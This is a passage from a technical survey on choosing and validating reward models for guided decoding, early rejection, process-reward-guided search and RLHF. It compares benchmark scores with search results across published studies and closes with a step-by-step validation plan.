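| Unmodified policy | 0.98 | 2 | not reported |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 663 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 657 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 642 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 338 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 107 |
| Policy trained with PPO | 2.05 | 2 | not reported |

FaRMA was much faster because one call scores every possible next token, while the slower token-by-token methods call the reward model separately for each of ten candidates. It also had the highest reward among the methods that leave the policy unchanged. That result doesn't establish that best reachable value is the better target, because FaRMA differs in architecture and training procedure too. On a dialogue task with 50 responses, CARDS, which applies an ordinary full-answer reward model to segments longer than a token, scored 1.92 and FaRMA scored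 1.80, a difference well within the margin of error.

ARGS probably improved on the unmodified policy, although its training doesn't guarantee meaningful scores for prefixes. PARGS, which does train on prefixes, was only 0.10 better than ARGS here. Training on prefixes can help a lot or hardly at all. In Rashid and colleagues' 2024 experiments guiding GPT2-large on summaries, PARGS had an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, and GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summaries 73% of the time. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, the rewards were −0.88 for PARGS and −0.97 for ARGS, and GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 49% of comparisons and ARGS in 40%.

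The extra computation depends heavily on the size of the reward model relative to the language model it guides. Deng and Raffel calculate that guiding GPT-2 Large with a reward model built on GPT-2 Small takes 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary decoding. Guiding LLaMA 65B with the same reward model takes only 3% more than ordinary decoding. Their reward model processes text in one direction and stores its earlier calculations, so it processes only the new token at each step.

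### Accuracy on half-finished answers

The most direct evidence on truncated answers comes from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026). Nikulkov trained reward models on the Skywork preference data, then read their scores on held-out pairs at the end of each response and halfway through. Seven standard models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, ordered 84 to 94% of pairs correctly at the end, but only 48 to 60% halfway through.

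Across these seven models, the two accuracies correlate at about 0.7, because the two largest models were best at finished answers and among half-finished ones. Whole-answer accuracy is therefore not completely uninformative. But it says little about reward models trained in different ways, as four versions built on Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Training method | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on whole answers | Accuracy halfway |
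|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.3 | 92.6% | 51.1% |
| ImplicitPRM, which derives token rewards from a DPO-style loss | 52.5 | 84.4% | 79.8% |
| TC-λ, which smooths scores across tokens | 67.6 | 92.3% | 71.7% |
| TCRM, Nikulkov's method | 68.1 | 92.5% | 84.7% |

The standard model and TCRM are less than a point apart on RewardBench 2 but 34 points apart when judging half a response. ImplicitPRM scores 15 points lower than the standard model on the benchmark but is far better at judging half a response. The leaderboard would probably mislead a team choosing between ImplicitPRM and the standard model for guided decoding.

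TCRM adds two terms to the usual loss, one pulling each prefix's score towards the score of the finished response and the other towards the score at the next token. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, TCRM's score dropped sharply at the mistake, while the standard model's scores fluctuated throughout. TCRM could also replace the separate value network in PPO, which reduced peak memory use by 27% without a detectable loss of quality.

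These scores only approximate expected values. High prefix scores tended to precede even higher final scores, so the model wasn't fully using the information in the prefix. The improvement also varied between datasets. A version trained and tested on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data reached 66.1% accuracy halfway through the answer, compared with 53.3% for a standard model.

Even an ideal score would not reach 100% on this test, because each label records which finished response won, and the second half of a response can change which one is better. In the example, nobody could predict the winner from A and B alone. The test also uses the continuations in the dataset, whereas guided decoding depends on how the team's own policy would continue the text.

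Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested ordinary reward models on the same Helpful and Harmless data. The models favoured the eventual winner in 57% of pairs after five tokens and in 60% after 50. They agreed more often, in over 65% of pairs, with language-model judges asked which prefix was better as it stood, which is a different question from which prefix will lead to the better answer.

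Xie and colleagues propose that reward models should aim for "score consistency", meaning that if one finished response outscores another, its prefixes should score at least as high as the other's. They prove that greedy search with such a model finds the response the model rates highest. But in the A and B example, a model can meet this condition only if A and B tie, because the ending worth 4 requires A to score at least as high as B, and the ending worth 1 requires the reverse.

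Human judgements provide weaker evidence. Rashid and colleagues asked two people to compare 40 pairs of summaries cut at different lengths. A full-answer reward model agreed with them on 80% of complete pairs and on 43 to 50% of truncated ones. Each length had only about ten pairs, and the team also removed ties, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The first part of a response can influence the quality of the finished response even if a standard reward model can't judge this accurately from the prefix. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes cutting the longer response in a pair to the length of the shorter one, letting a language model complete it and scoring the result with ArmoRM. The ranking of the two responses usually stayed the same.

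### Discarding weak samples early

Early rejection uses partial scores less aggressively. The system starts many responses, scores them partway through and stops the ones with the lowest scores. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this whenever the GPU is about to run out of memory, typically discarding half of the responses.

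This can work even if partial scores are only moderately informative. Suppose partial and final scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. They would rank only 67% of pairs in the same order. But discarding the lower half of 1,000 responses by partial score would remove the one with the highest final score only about 3% of the time, because a response with a final score that high usually has an above-average partial score too. Guided decoding that keeps only one candidate at every token would lose the best candidate whenever another had a higher partial score.

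In one example, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses and scored them after 256 tokens. An ideal cutoff would have kept the eventual winner and saved 85.5% of the tokens, though nobody could have known it in advance. With one combination of policy and reward model, their method on a single GPU matched the reward of best-of-N on 16 to 32 GPUs.

A high correlation between partial and final scores shows only that the reward model agrees with itself, so independent judgements matter. GPT-4-Turbo compared the selected answers with those from best-of-120:

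| Policy | Win rate of best-of-3,840 | Win rate of early rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

Early rejection did better with two of the three policies. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation between partial and final scores to vary between prompts, so a fixed rejection rate will be too low for some prompts and too high for others.

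*TreeBoN* (2024) gives examples in which scores from FsfairX, a reward model on the original RewardBench leaderboard, fluctuate from sentence to sentence. A response with a low partial score could still finish with a high one. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a more favourable result in mathematics, where a process reward model's scores after 32 to 64 tokens reliably predicted its final scores. Rejecting low-scoring partial answers early improved accuracy by up to 3.5% for a Qwen policy but by at most 0.3% for a Llama policy.

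Rejecting a prefix is safe only when no continuation could make the response acceptable. If a prompt forbids the letter "u", a program can discard any prefix that contains one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes such a check as sound and notes that learned scores generally don't offer this guarantee.

### Choosing blocks instead of tokens

Scoring longer blocks gives the reward model more text to judge and avoids many awkward cuts. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that stopping at an arbitrary token can lower a good response's score merely because it ends mid-word.

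Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* that the scores of partial and complete responses correlate positively. They got the best results by sampling more candidates for the first blocks than for later ones, which suggests that early choices matter enough to justify a wider search even when the reward model has little text to score.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this schedule beat the unguided policy more often than best-of-30 did, on the same budget, in 31 of 32 combinations of policy and task. On the Helpful and Harmless prompts, its win rate averaged 76.9% across eight policies, compared with 70.5% for best-of-30. The reward model for those prompts was an ordinary preference model.

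Xie and colleagues compared token-by-token and block-by-block guidance, first with an ordinary reward model and then with one that they had retrained on prefixes. GPT-4 judged how often the guided answers beat or tied with unguided ones:

| Search | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary → retrained | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS, token by token | 56.3% → 57.0% | 52.7% → 55.3% |
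| Block by block | 68.0% → 74.3% | 66.0% → 70.3% |

Retraining helped, but block size mattered more. The ordinary reward model did better with blocks than the retrained one did with single tokens. A team that has only a full-answer reward model therefore has reason to try scoring longer blocks before training a model on prefixes.

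## Guiding step-by-step search: do process reward benchmarks predict results?

A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps, so its training covers unfinished solutions, unlike that of an ordinary reward model. PRM benchmarks test whether the model can find mistakes. But a search must choose which partial solution to continue, and the one without mistakes isn't always the best choice.

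### Correct steps and promising paths

Suppose a policy has to find the last digit of 7^100 and has written two partial solutions. Solution A multiplies out the powers of 7 one by one. Every step so far is correct, but the policy usually makes arithmetic errors later, and only 20% of its completions reach the right answer. Solution B looks for a repeating pattern in the last digits but gives 7³ as 342 instead of 343. The policy usually corrects this error, and 70% of its completions reach the right answer. A PRM that scores correctness should prefer A, while one that estimates value, the chance of still reaching the right answer, should prefer B.

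What a PRM learns depends on who or what labels the steps. Labels from human annotators train it to predict whether a step is correct. In PRM800K, the main public set of human step labels, annotators stopped at the first error in each solution. Labels from a language model that checks each step also train the PRM to predict correctness, to the extent that the model judges the steps correctly. Monte Carlo rollouts train it to predict a step's value, which a system estimates by completing the solution several times from that step, often eight, and counting the right answers. A soft label is the share of completions that succeed, while a hard label marks the step correct if any completion succeeds, which is closer to measuring whether the right answer is reachable.

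Hard labels from rollouts can be poor evidence of correctness. If a problem is so difficult that the policy succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, there is a 66% chance that all eight completions fail and the step gets the label "wrong". If the policy recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time, there is a 94% chance that the step gets the label "correct".

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared rollout labels with expert ones and found both correct steps marked wrong and wrong steps marked correct. The first error was most common on problems that the completing model rarely solved. With a stronger Qwen model, which often corrected mistakes, the second was most common on problems that it usually solved. Their remedy favours problems that the model usually solves, softens the labels just before the first apparent error, and adjusts for the model's usual success rate.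 It raised a PRM's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes, from 19.9 to 59.1. But a label that overstates a step's correctness may still be accurate about its value. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time, a search that uses this policy should take that into account when scoring the step.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that 12 language models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. They ignored later steps because a valid step that builds on an earlier error is hard to classify as right or wrong. The team kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

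A process reward model (PRM) must find the first error in each flawed solution and accept each flawless one. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two groups, which penalizes a PRM that accepts or rejects nearly everything. One PRM found the first error in 29.8% of flawed olympiad-level solutions and accepted 86.1% of flawless ones, so it scored 44.3, compared with an ordinary average of 58.0.

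*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert particular kinds of error into correct PRM800K solutions. It has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps in nine categories, including contradictions, missing conditions and redundant steps. This test can be far from what a search needs, since a redundant step, for example, uses extra tokens but needn't make the answer wrong.

Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs' PRMBench scores with their best-of-8 results and found a rank correlation of −0.05. This is weak evidence that the scores and results are unrelated, because the best-of-8 averages ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. The study also gives two PRMBench scores for Skywork-PRM-7B, 65.1 and 36.2, and using the lower one would change the correlation to about −0.5.

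### Labels that help one test and hurt the other

The clearest conflict between step benchmarks and best-of-N comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different step labels. Each PRM then chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven mathematics tests:

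| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best ProcessBench score but a lower best-of-8 average than the team's rollouts. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in their labels. There too, rollouts did slightly better at best-of-8 and clearly worse on ProcessBench.

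The advantage of rollouts at best-of-8 is less certain than their disadvantage on ProcessBench. Their one-point lead over human labels would shrink to 0.4 points without a single test, Minerva Math. A majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, and none of the four PRMs beat it. The table is therefore better evidence that a 16-point lead on ProcessBench can bring no benefit in best-of-8 than that rollouts are the best labels for best-of-8.

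Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflict to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step rises from 3.5% for school arithmetic to 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A PRM that detects these errors gives the solutions lower scores, which can hurt its best-of-8 result because best-of-8 counts only the final answer. Most of the open PRMs they tested missed the error in more than half of these solutions.

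Some PRMs also mainly judged the final answer. For four of them, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest step score came at the last step in over 40% of solutions. A solution's overall score is usually the product or minimum of its step scores, so the lowest score has the most influence. Zhang and colleagues regard good best-of-8 results from such PRMs as inflated. That criticism holds for a tutoring product that shows students the working, but the gains are real for a team that needs only correct answers.

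The label source also affects how a team should combine the step scores. Multiplying correctness scores makes sense because one wrong step spoils the derivation. Value scores estimate the chance of success, so scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 mean that chance has risen to 95%, yet their product is 0.38. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score usually worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. A team that compares PRMs under one rule may reject a PRM only because the rule doesn't suit it.

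Across the 11 PRMs in the study, including earlier public ones, published ProcessBench and best-of-8 scores correlate at 0.84. The correlation falls to 0.33 without the Qwen team's two final models, which combine rollout and judge labels and lead on both measures. The team's ordinary whole-answer reward model scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench but 68.9% at best-of-8, almost level with the best PRM's 69.3%.

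### Does the conflict extend to guided search?

Zhang and colleagues also tried greedy search, in which the policy proposes eight next steps and the system keeps only the one that the PRM scores highest. They used a more general policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | ProcessBench score of the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | – | 57.4% |
| Greedy search, Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 62.2% |
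| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 63.5% |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 66.6% |
| Best-of-8, whole-answer reward model, 72B | 38.9 | 66.5% |

The smaller Qwen PRM beat Skywork by 31 points on ProcessBench but by only 1.3 points in search. Nearly all of the search lead came from one of the seven tests, which covered general science and mathematics. Even with the largest PRM, search only matched best-of-8 with a whole-answer model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that value models may suit search better because a locally correct step need not lead to the right answer.

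Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, provide a more direct test. They represent a partial solution as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For each new step, their PRM estimates the probability α that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability β that it repairs a flawed one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, its new score is:

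p · (1 − α) + (1 − p) · β

Suppose a solution has a score of 0.30 after a likely mistake, and the next step probably corrects it, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.60. The score rises to 0.71. The team could train this PRM on step labels, on whether the final answers were right, or on both. They then used it for best-of-N and for beam search with four partial solutions kept and eight continuations of each:

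| Training labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4% | 72.2% |

Of the first two versions, the one trained on step labels scored higher on ProcessBench, but the one trained on final-answer labels did almost 10 points better in beam search. The amount of data could explain part of this difference, because the step labels came from only a fifth of PRM800K and the team had more solutions with answer labels. Someone choosing between these two PRMs by ProcessBench score would still have picked the one that was much worse for beam search. The combined version did best on all three measures, so a PRM can be good at both finding errors and guiding search. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the beam search score by 3.3 points but the ProcessBench score by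 only 1.3, because ProcessBench doesn't count recovery after the first error.

### How much each search relies on early scores

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, kept the policy and PRM fixed and changed the search. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Use of scores before the end | Accuracy |
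|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by last score | None | 72.7% |
| Beam search | Keeps the best four partial solutions at each step | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | Keeps only the best one | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | Keeps only the best one | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) | Chooses branches by the scores of finished solutions | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | Always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree | 46.0% |

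At least one of the eight independently sampled solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the policy often produced a correct answer that the PRM didn't choose. The first five methods score similarly, and the differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS are not statistically significant. The tree searches therefore generated considerably more text than best-of-8 without a detectable benefit.

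The correlation between PRM scores and final-answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This helps explain why methods that depend more on early scores can do worse. Best-of-8 completes every solution before choosing one. MCTS also completes solutions, then passes their scores back to the branches they came from. Beam search keeps a good partial solution as long as it ranks among the top four, while greedy search drops it as soon as another candidate scores higher. Going from 6 to 20 candidates gave greedy search more good steps to choose from but also more chances to pick an overrated one.

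Best-first search also has to compare partial solutions of different lengths. If early scores are too high, it keeps returning to short ones instead of finishing longer ones. It completed fewer solutions than the other methods, so its 46.0% reflects unfinished attempts as well as poor choices.

Even a perfect value score would usually correlate less with the outcome at early steps, because later steps can still change the outcome. The falling correlation therefore doesn't prove that the PRM is worse at judging early steps. A fair test compares the score at each step with the policy's actual success rate from that step. The correlation was also generally lower on problems unlike those in the PRM's training data, so measuring it on familiar problems could give too high an estimate.

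### Evidence that better step scores improve search

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, report that gains on step benchmarks carry over to search. Their model, PathFinder-PRM, first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses those predictions to score the step. It scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench (67.7 to 65.5) and in greedy search (48.3% to 46.8%), but lower on ProcessBench (69.5 to 73.5), so the two benchmarks favor different models.

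The search comparison isn't reliable. Pala and colleagues took the other models' results from an earlier paper, and PathFinder's lead depends on one test, College MATH, where it scored 55.0% and Qwen scored 39.0%. Every version of PathFinder scored at least 53.5% on that test, while none of the copied results exceeded 41.0%, which suggests a difference in setup. Without College MATH, Qwen would lead 48.3% to 46.9%. The PRMBench result also needs caution because PathFinder trained on PRM800K, the data the benchmark comes from. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for this reason.

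PathFinder's own variants offer a fairer comparison:

| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3% |
| More automatically labelled data | 68.8 | 67.4 | 47.5% |
| No separate error types | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4% |
| No separate error prediction | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5% |
| PRM800K data only | 65.2 | 65.0 | 46.9% |

The full model leads on all three measures, but the order of the other four models varies between measures. The full model's search advantage over the version without separate error types comes almost entirely from two small competition tests, where it helped solve about six more of the 70 problems.

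The copied results are still useful for comparing the other PRMs. Across nine of them, ProcessBench scores and greedy search results correlate at about 0.64. Without Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which leads on both, the correlation drops to about 0.2. As with best-of-8, ProcessBench scores identify an outstanding PRM but are little help in ranking the rest.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) shows that whether a wider search helps can depend on the quality of the score. When beam search ranked partial solutions by the probability the policy assigned them, widening the beam from one to four left accuracy unchanged for a Qwen policy and lowered it by 5.4 points for a Llama policy and 3.9 for a Mistral policy. When the same algorithm used a PRM's scores, widening the beam raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. These results are compatible with those of Cinquin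 and colleagues, whose baseline was best-of-8 rather than a beam of one.

### Overoptimization at every step

Best-of-N gives an overrated answer one chance to win, whereas step-level search repeats the selection many times. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this repeated selection with a model in which a partial solution is viable if some continuation reaches the right answer. The PRM's score is the true value plus a bounded systematic error and random normal noise. Both errors may shrink as the solution nears its end.

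Suppose a viable candidate's true value is 2 points above that of each non-viable one, and the noise in the PRM's scores has a standard deviation of 1. The PRM then ranks the viable candidate higher in 92% of viable and non-viable pairs. Greedy search picks a non-viable candidate 8% of the time when there is one, 18% when there are three and 41% when there are 15. Keeping the four highest-scoring of the 16 candidates reduces the chance of losing the viable one to about 11%. A weak policy makes these errors more likely because it supplies fewer viable candidates and more non-viable ones.

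These risks accumulate. If a search has a 5% chance of losing its last viable path at each step, it has only a 46% chance of still having one after 15 steps. Such a loss is irreversible by Joo and Klabjan's definition, but in practice viability is a matter of degree, since a policy that often corrects itself may recover from most mistakes.

Their remedy is to avoid filling the beam with similar partial solutions, because the PRM may overrate them all for the same reason. The system chooses the set that maximizes:

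sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs in the set)

Each partial solution has a similarity of 1 with itself, and B sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9, score 0.90 and 0.88, and a different approach scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 with the first. With B = 0.3, the near-copies total 1.78 − 0.58 = 1.20 after the penalty, while the first solution and the different approach total 1.70 − 0.44 = 1.26, so the search keeps the more varied pair. Joo and Klabjan prove that, if the PRM's errors vary smoothly between similar solutions, the penalty equals the largest total error the PRM could make on the chosen set.

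They tested the method with two small policies, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, four mathematics tests and budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. It was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 combinations of policy, test and budget. The reported average improvement over ordinary PRM-guided beam search is 17 to 35%, but this is a relative figure inflated by results on two 30-problem competition tests. In absolute terms, the published accuracies rise by about 2.1 percentage points on average. Ordinary beam search was 0.6 points worse than best-of-N, while the new method was 1.4 points better. The method added less than 1% to the running time.

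### Long reasoning and agents

First-error labels are less useful for models that revise their own work. In best-of-N tests by Gan and colleagues, a conventional PRM trained only on step labels improved on a single answer for five of six policies. The exception was a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which often revisits earlier steps. For this policy, the PRM lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 46.0%, while a value model trained on final answers raised it to 62.4%. The PRM probably did worse here because its training data included few examples of reasoning after an error, so it had little basis for recognizing a successful correction.

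For agents, *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that a single score at the end of a long task is often too little to guide a search, and introduces a benchmark of step scores for tool-using language models. A good result on such a benchmark will help only if the PRM can produce the same scores during the search. *GPRM* (2026) shows how a PRM can depend on text the search hasn't written yet. Its PRM judges each step using the steps that follow. ProcessBench supplies those steps, but a live search must first complete every candidate. With eight candidates at each of ten steps, it would write as much text as 44 full solutions, compared with 8 for best-of-8.

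### Choosing between best-of-N, beam search and tree search

Cinquin and colleagues choose search methods based on which of a PRM's scores are reliable. If only the scores for finished solutions are reliable, the search should rely on those. If the scores estimate value accurately at every step, greedy search would be enough. Their own PRM fell between these two cases.

A team can find out where its PRM stands by taking pairs of candidate steps that continue the same partial solution, at several depths. It completes each candidate perhaps 16 times with its own policy and keeps the pairs whose success rates clearly differ. The share of these pairs in which the PRM prefers the more successful candidate is its accuracy at that depth. Comparing candidates for the same problem matters because a PRM can otherwise look accurate just by giving easy problems higher scores. The results suggest the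 following choices, although no study has tested them as a rule:

| Measured accuracy | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Near chance until the solution is almost complete | Best-of-N, or MCTS guided by finished solutions if the budget is large |
| Useful from the middle onwards | Independent sampling up to that point, then beam search with several varied solutions |
| High at every depth | Beam search, or greedy search if the budget is small |
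| High at every depth, with scores that mean the same at different depths | Best-first search becomes an option |

The more often a search discards candidates, the more reliably it must keep a viable path each time. To match the 72.7% that best-of-8 achieved in Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, a search with ten rounds of discarding would have to keep a viable path about 97% of the time in each round, even if it made no other mistakes. With the noise in the earlier example, a search that kept four of 16 candidates would do so only 89% of the time. The team could discard candidates less often, keep more of them each time, or use best-of-N.

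## Running a validation study on your own policy and search

A validation study measures how much each candidate reward model improves a team's own policy under the search the team plans to run. The cheapest steps come first, so that the team can drop weak candidates before training a policy. The costs below are rough estimates for four reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, 300 prompts with 64 responses each, and PPO runs as expensive as those by Malik and colleagues.

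| Step | Approximate cost | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the policy, prompts, search method and budget | A written plan | A good result for a different use |
| 2. Drop weak candidates with public benchmarks | Minutes per candidate | Broken or wrongly configured reward models |
| 3. Sample and label the policy's responses | 19,200 responses and 140 hours of labelling | Skill that doesn't extend to this policy's text |
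| 4. Plot gold reward against N | An hour or two of scoring | Overoptimization within the budget |
| 5. Measure accuracy, reward variance and, for guided search, scores by depth | Little for the first two; 19,200 continuations for depth | A weak training signal, or uninformative scores for prefixes |
| 6. Run short training trials | About 1,700 GPU-hours for three finalists | Flaws that appear only once the policy changes |
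| 7. Retest after changes | Part of steps 3 to 6 | Evidence that no longer applies |

A team that will only use best-of-N can skip the training trials, which account for most of the computing cost.

### Fixing the use in advance

The plan should be specific enough for someone else to run, for example "best-of-64 on customers' questions, at the temperature we use in the product". The prompts should also come from the product, because Wen and colleagues found that even paraphrasing the test prompts weakened the link between accuracy and PPO results.

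The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* treats rubrics, judge prompts, thresholds and score normalization as parts of the reward function and recommends keeping a versioned record of them. By that standard, a language-model judge with a new prompt is a new candidate in the validation study.

Before running the study, the team should also decide how it will pick the winner and what improvement would justify switching. Otherwise, it could choose a measure that favours the reward model it already liked. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly fixed their forecasts and main analyses before their main set of 54 training runs.

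### Dropping weak candidates with public benchmarks

Published correlations look like a reason to let the benchmark choose the winner. To see how much a correlation r from n reward models can support, convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

The correlation of 0.77 between human preference accuracy and DPO results came from only nine reward models, and Fisher's z-transformation gives it a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.95. The correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results came from 113 reward models. Its interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if those models were independent, but they aren't. If they carried only as much information as 20 independent models, the interval would be 0.70 to 0.95.

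Even an exact correlation would describe the wrong group, because a team chooses from a shortlist of good models. Suppose benchmark scores on the shortlist have 0.3 times the spread of those in the study. The range-restriction formula then gives:

0.87 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.87² + 0.87² × 0.3²) = 0.47

If scores and results are roughly normally distributed, picking the benchmark leader from this shortlist gives, on average, 47% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect test would give.

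The benchmark is therefore best used to remove clearly weak candidates, with a lenient cutoff because a low-scoring model can still train a good policy, as RM-Gemma-2B did for Shang and colleagues. A very low score is also a reason to check the software, since a reward model that receives text in the wrong format can look much worse than it is.

### Sampling and labelling responses

Using the policy's own responses may not make pairwise accuracy a better predictor of search performance, but the team needs them to see which answers the search would return. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best sample from your own policy. In its experiments on image captions, retraining a reward model on verified outputs from the policy improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy.

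If a program can check the responses, the team can label all 19,200. If it needs human annotators, it can save work by labelling only the responses that a search would return. For each prompt, these are the first response and the ones that each candidate reward model scores highest among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Four candidates would select at most 13 different responses per prompt, or 3,900 in total, which would take up to 130 hours to label at two minutes each. Annotators shouldn't know which reward model selected a response.

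The chosen answers are better than typical ones, so they are unsuitable for measuring ordinary accuracy. Annotators therefore also compare two random responses to each prompt, which takes another ten hours.

### Plotting gold reward against N

For each candidate, the team plots the average gold reward of the chosen answers at N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, along with the reward model's own score. If the gold reward starts to fall while the score keeps rising, the search is overoptimizing within the budget. When questions have a single correct answer, majority voting is a useful baseline because several process reward models failed to beat it.

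The number of prompts limits how precisely the study can compare candidates. Suppose people judge each answer acceptable or not, and two candidates' choices get different verdicts on 20% of prompts. The 95% interval for the difference between the candidates is then about ±5 points with 300 prompts and ±2.5 points with 1,200. The team can start with 300, drop the candidates that are clearly behind, and label only the two leaders' choices at the planned N on another 900 prompts. That adds at most 1,800 labels, or 60 hours.

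### Checking the training signal

For RLHF, the team also measures normalised reward variance, both for each prompt and on average, and uses the labelled pairs to measure on-policy and harm-aware accuracy.

Wang and colleagues add a way to forecast what the policy will do more of if the team replaces one reward model with another. The team samples about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, scores them with both models, and subtracts the old score from the new one. For each prompt, it then computes the covariance between this difference and a feature of the responses, such as length. Suppose four responses have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and their scores change by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The covariance is the average product of the two deviations from their means:

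(45 + 5 + 5 + 45) / 4 = 25

The positive covariance predicts longer responses than under the old model. If every score rose by 0.5, the covariance would be zero and the forecast would be no change in length.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models to value headers, lists, summaries and links more or less than before. They left out two of the eight altered models because responses ran to the length limit. For the other six, the method's forecast had the same sign at every starting policy for 20 changes, and it predicted the direction of all 20 correctly. It also explained 82% of the variation in how much formatting and length changed.

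The team can forecast quality by using a stronger judge's score in place of length, but this forecast doesn't hold for as long. Wang and colleagues used the method to rank the six altered models by how far the reward model's score would diverge from the gold score. The predicted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the results after 20 to 30 training steps, but −0.77 after 160 to 200. For three ordinary replacements, such as a reward model trained on more data, the predicted order held throughout. All the policies had only 1.7 billion parameters.

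### Checking scores for unfinished text

If the search will score prefixes, the team can adapt the depth test for process reward models. Suppose the team cuts four responses to each of 100 prompts at three depths and completes each prefix 16 times. That produces 19,200 completions, so a program or a stronger judge has to label them. For each prompt, the team then correlates the reward model's scores at each depth with the average gold reward of each prefix's completions. A correlation near zero at the early depths rules out any search that discards candidates there.

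### Do stated reasons or robustness predict better?

Generative reward models explain their verdicts, so a test can check the explanation as well as the verdict. *R-Align* counts a verdict only if it is correct and its reasons match those in a reference judgement. Gemini 3 Pro decides whether the reasons match. The paper reports that this measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with RLHF results on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

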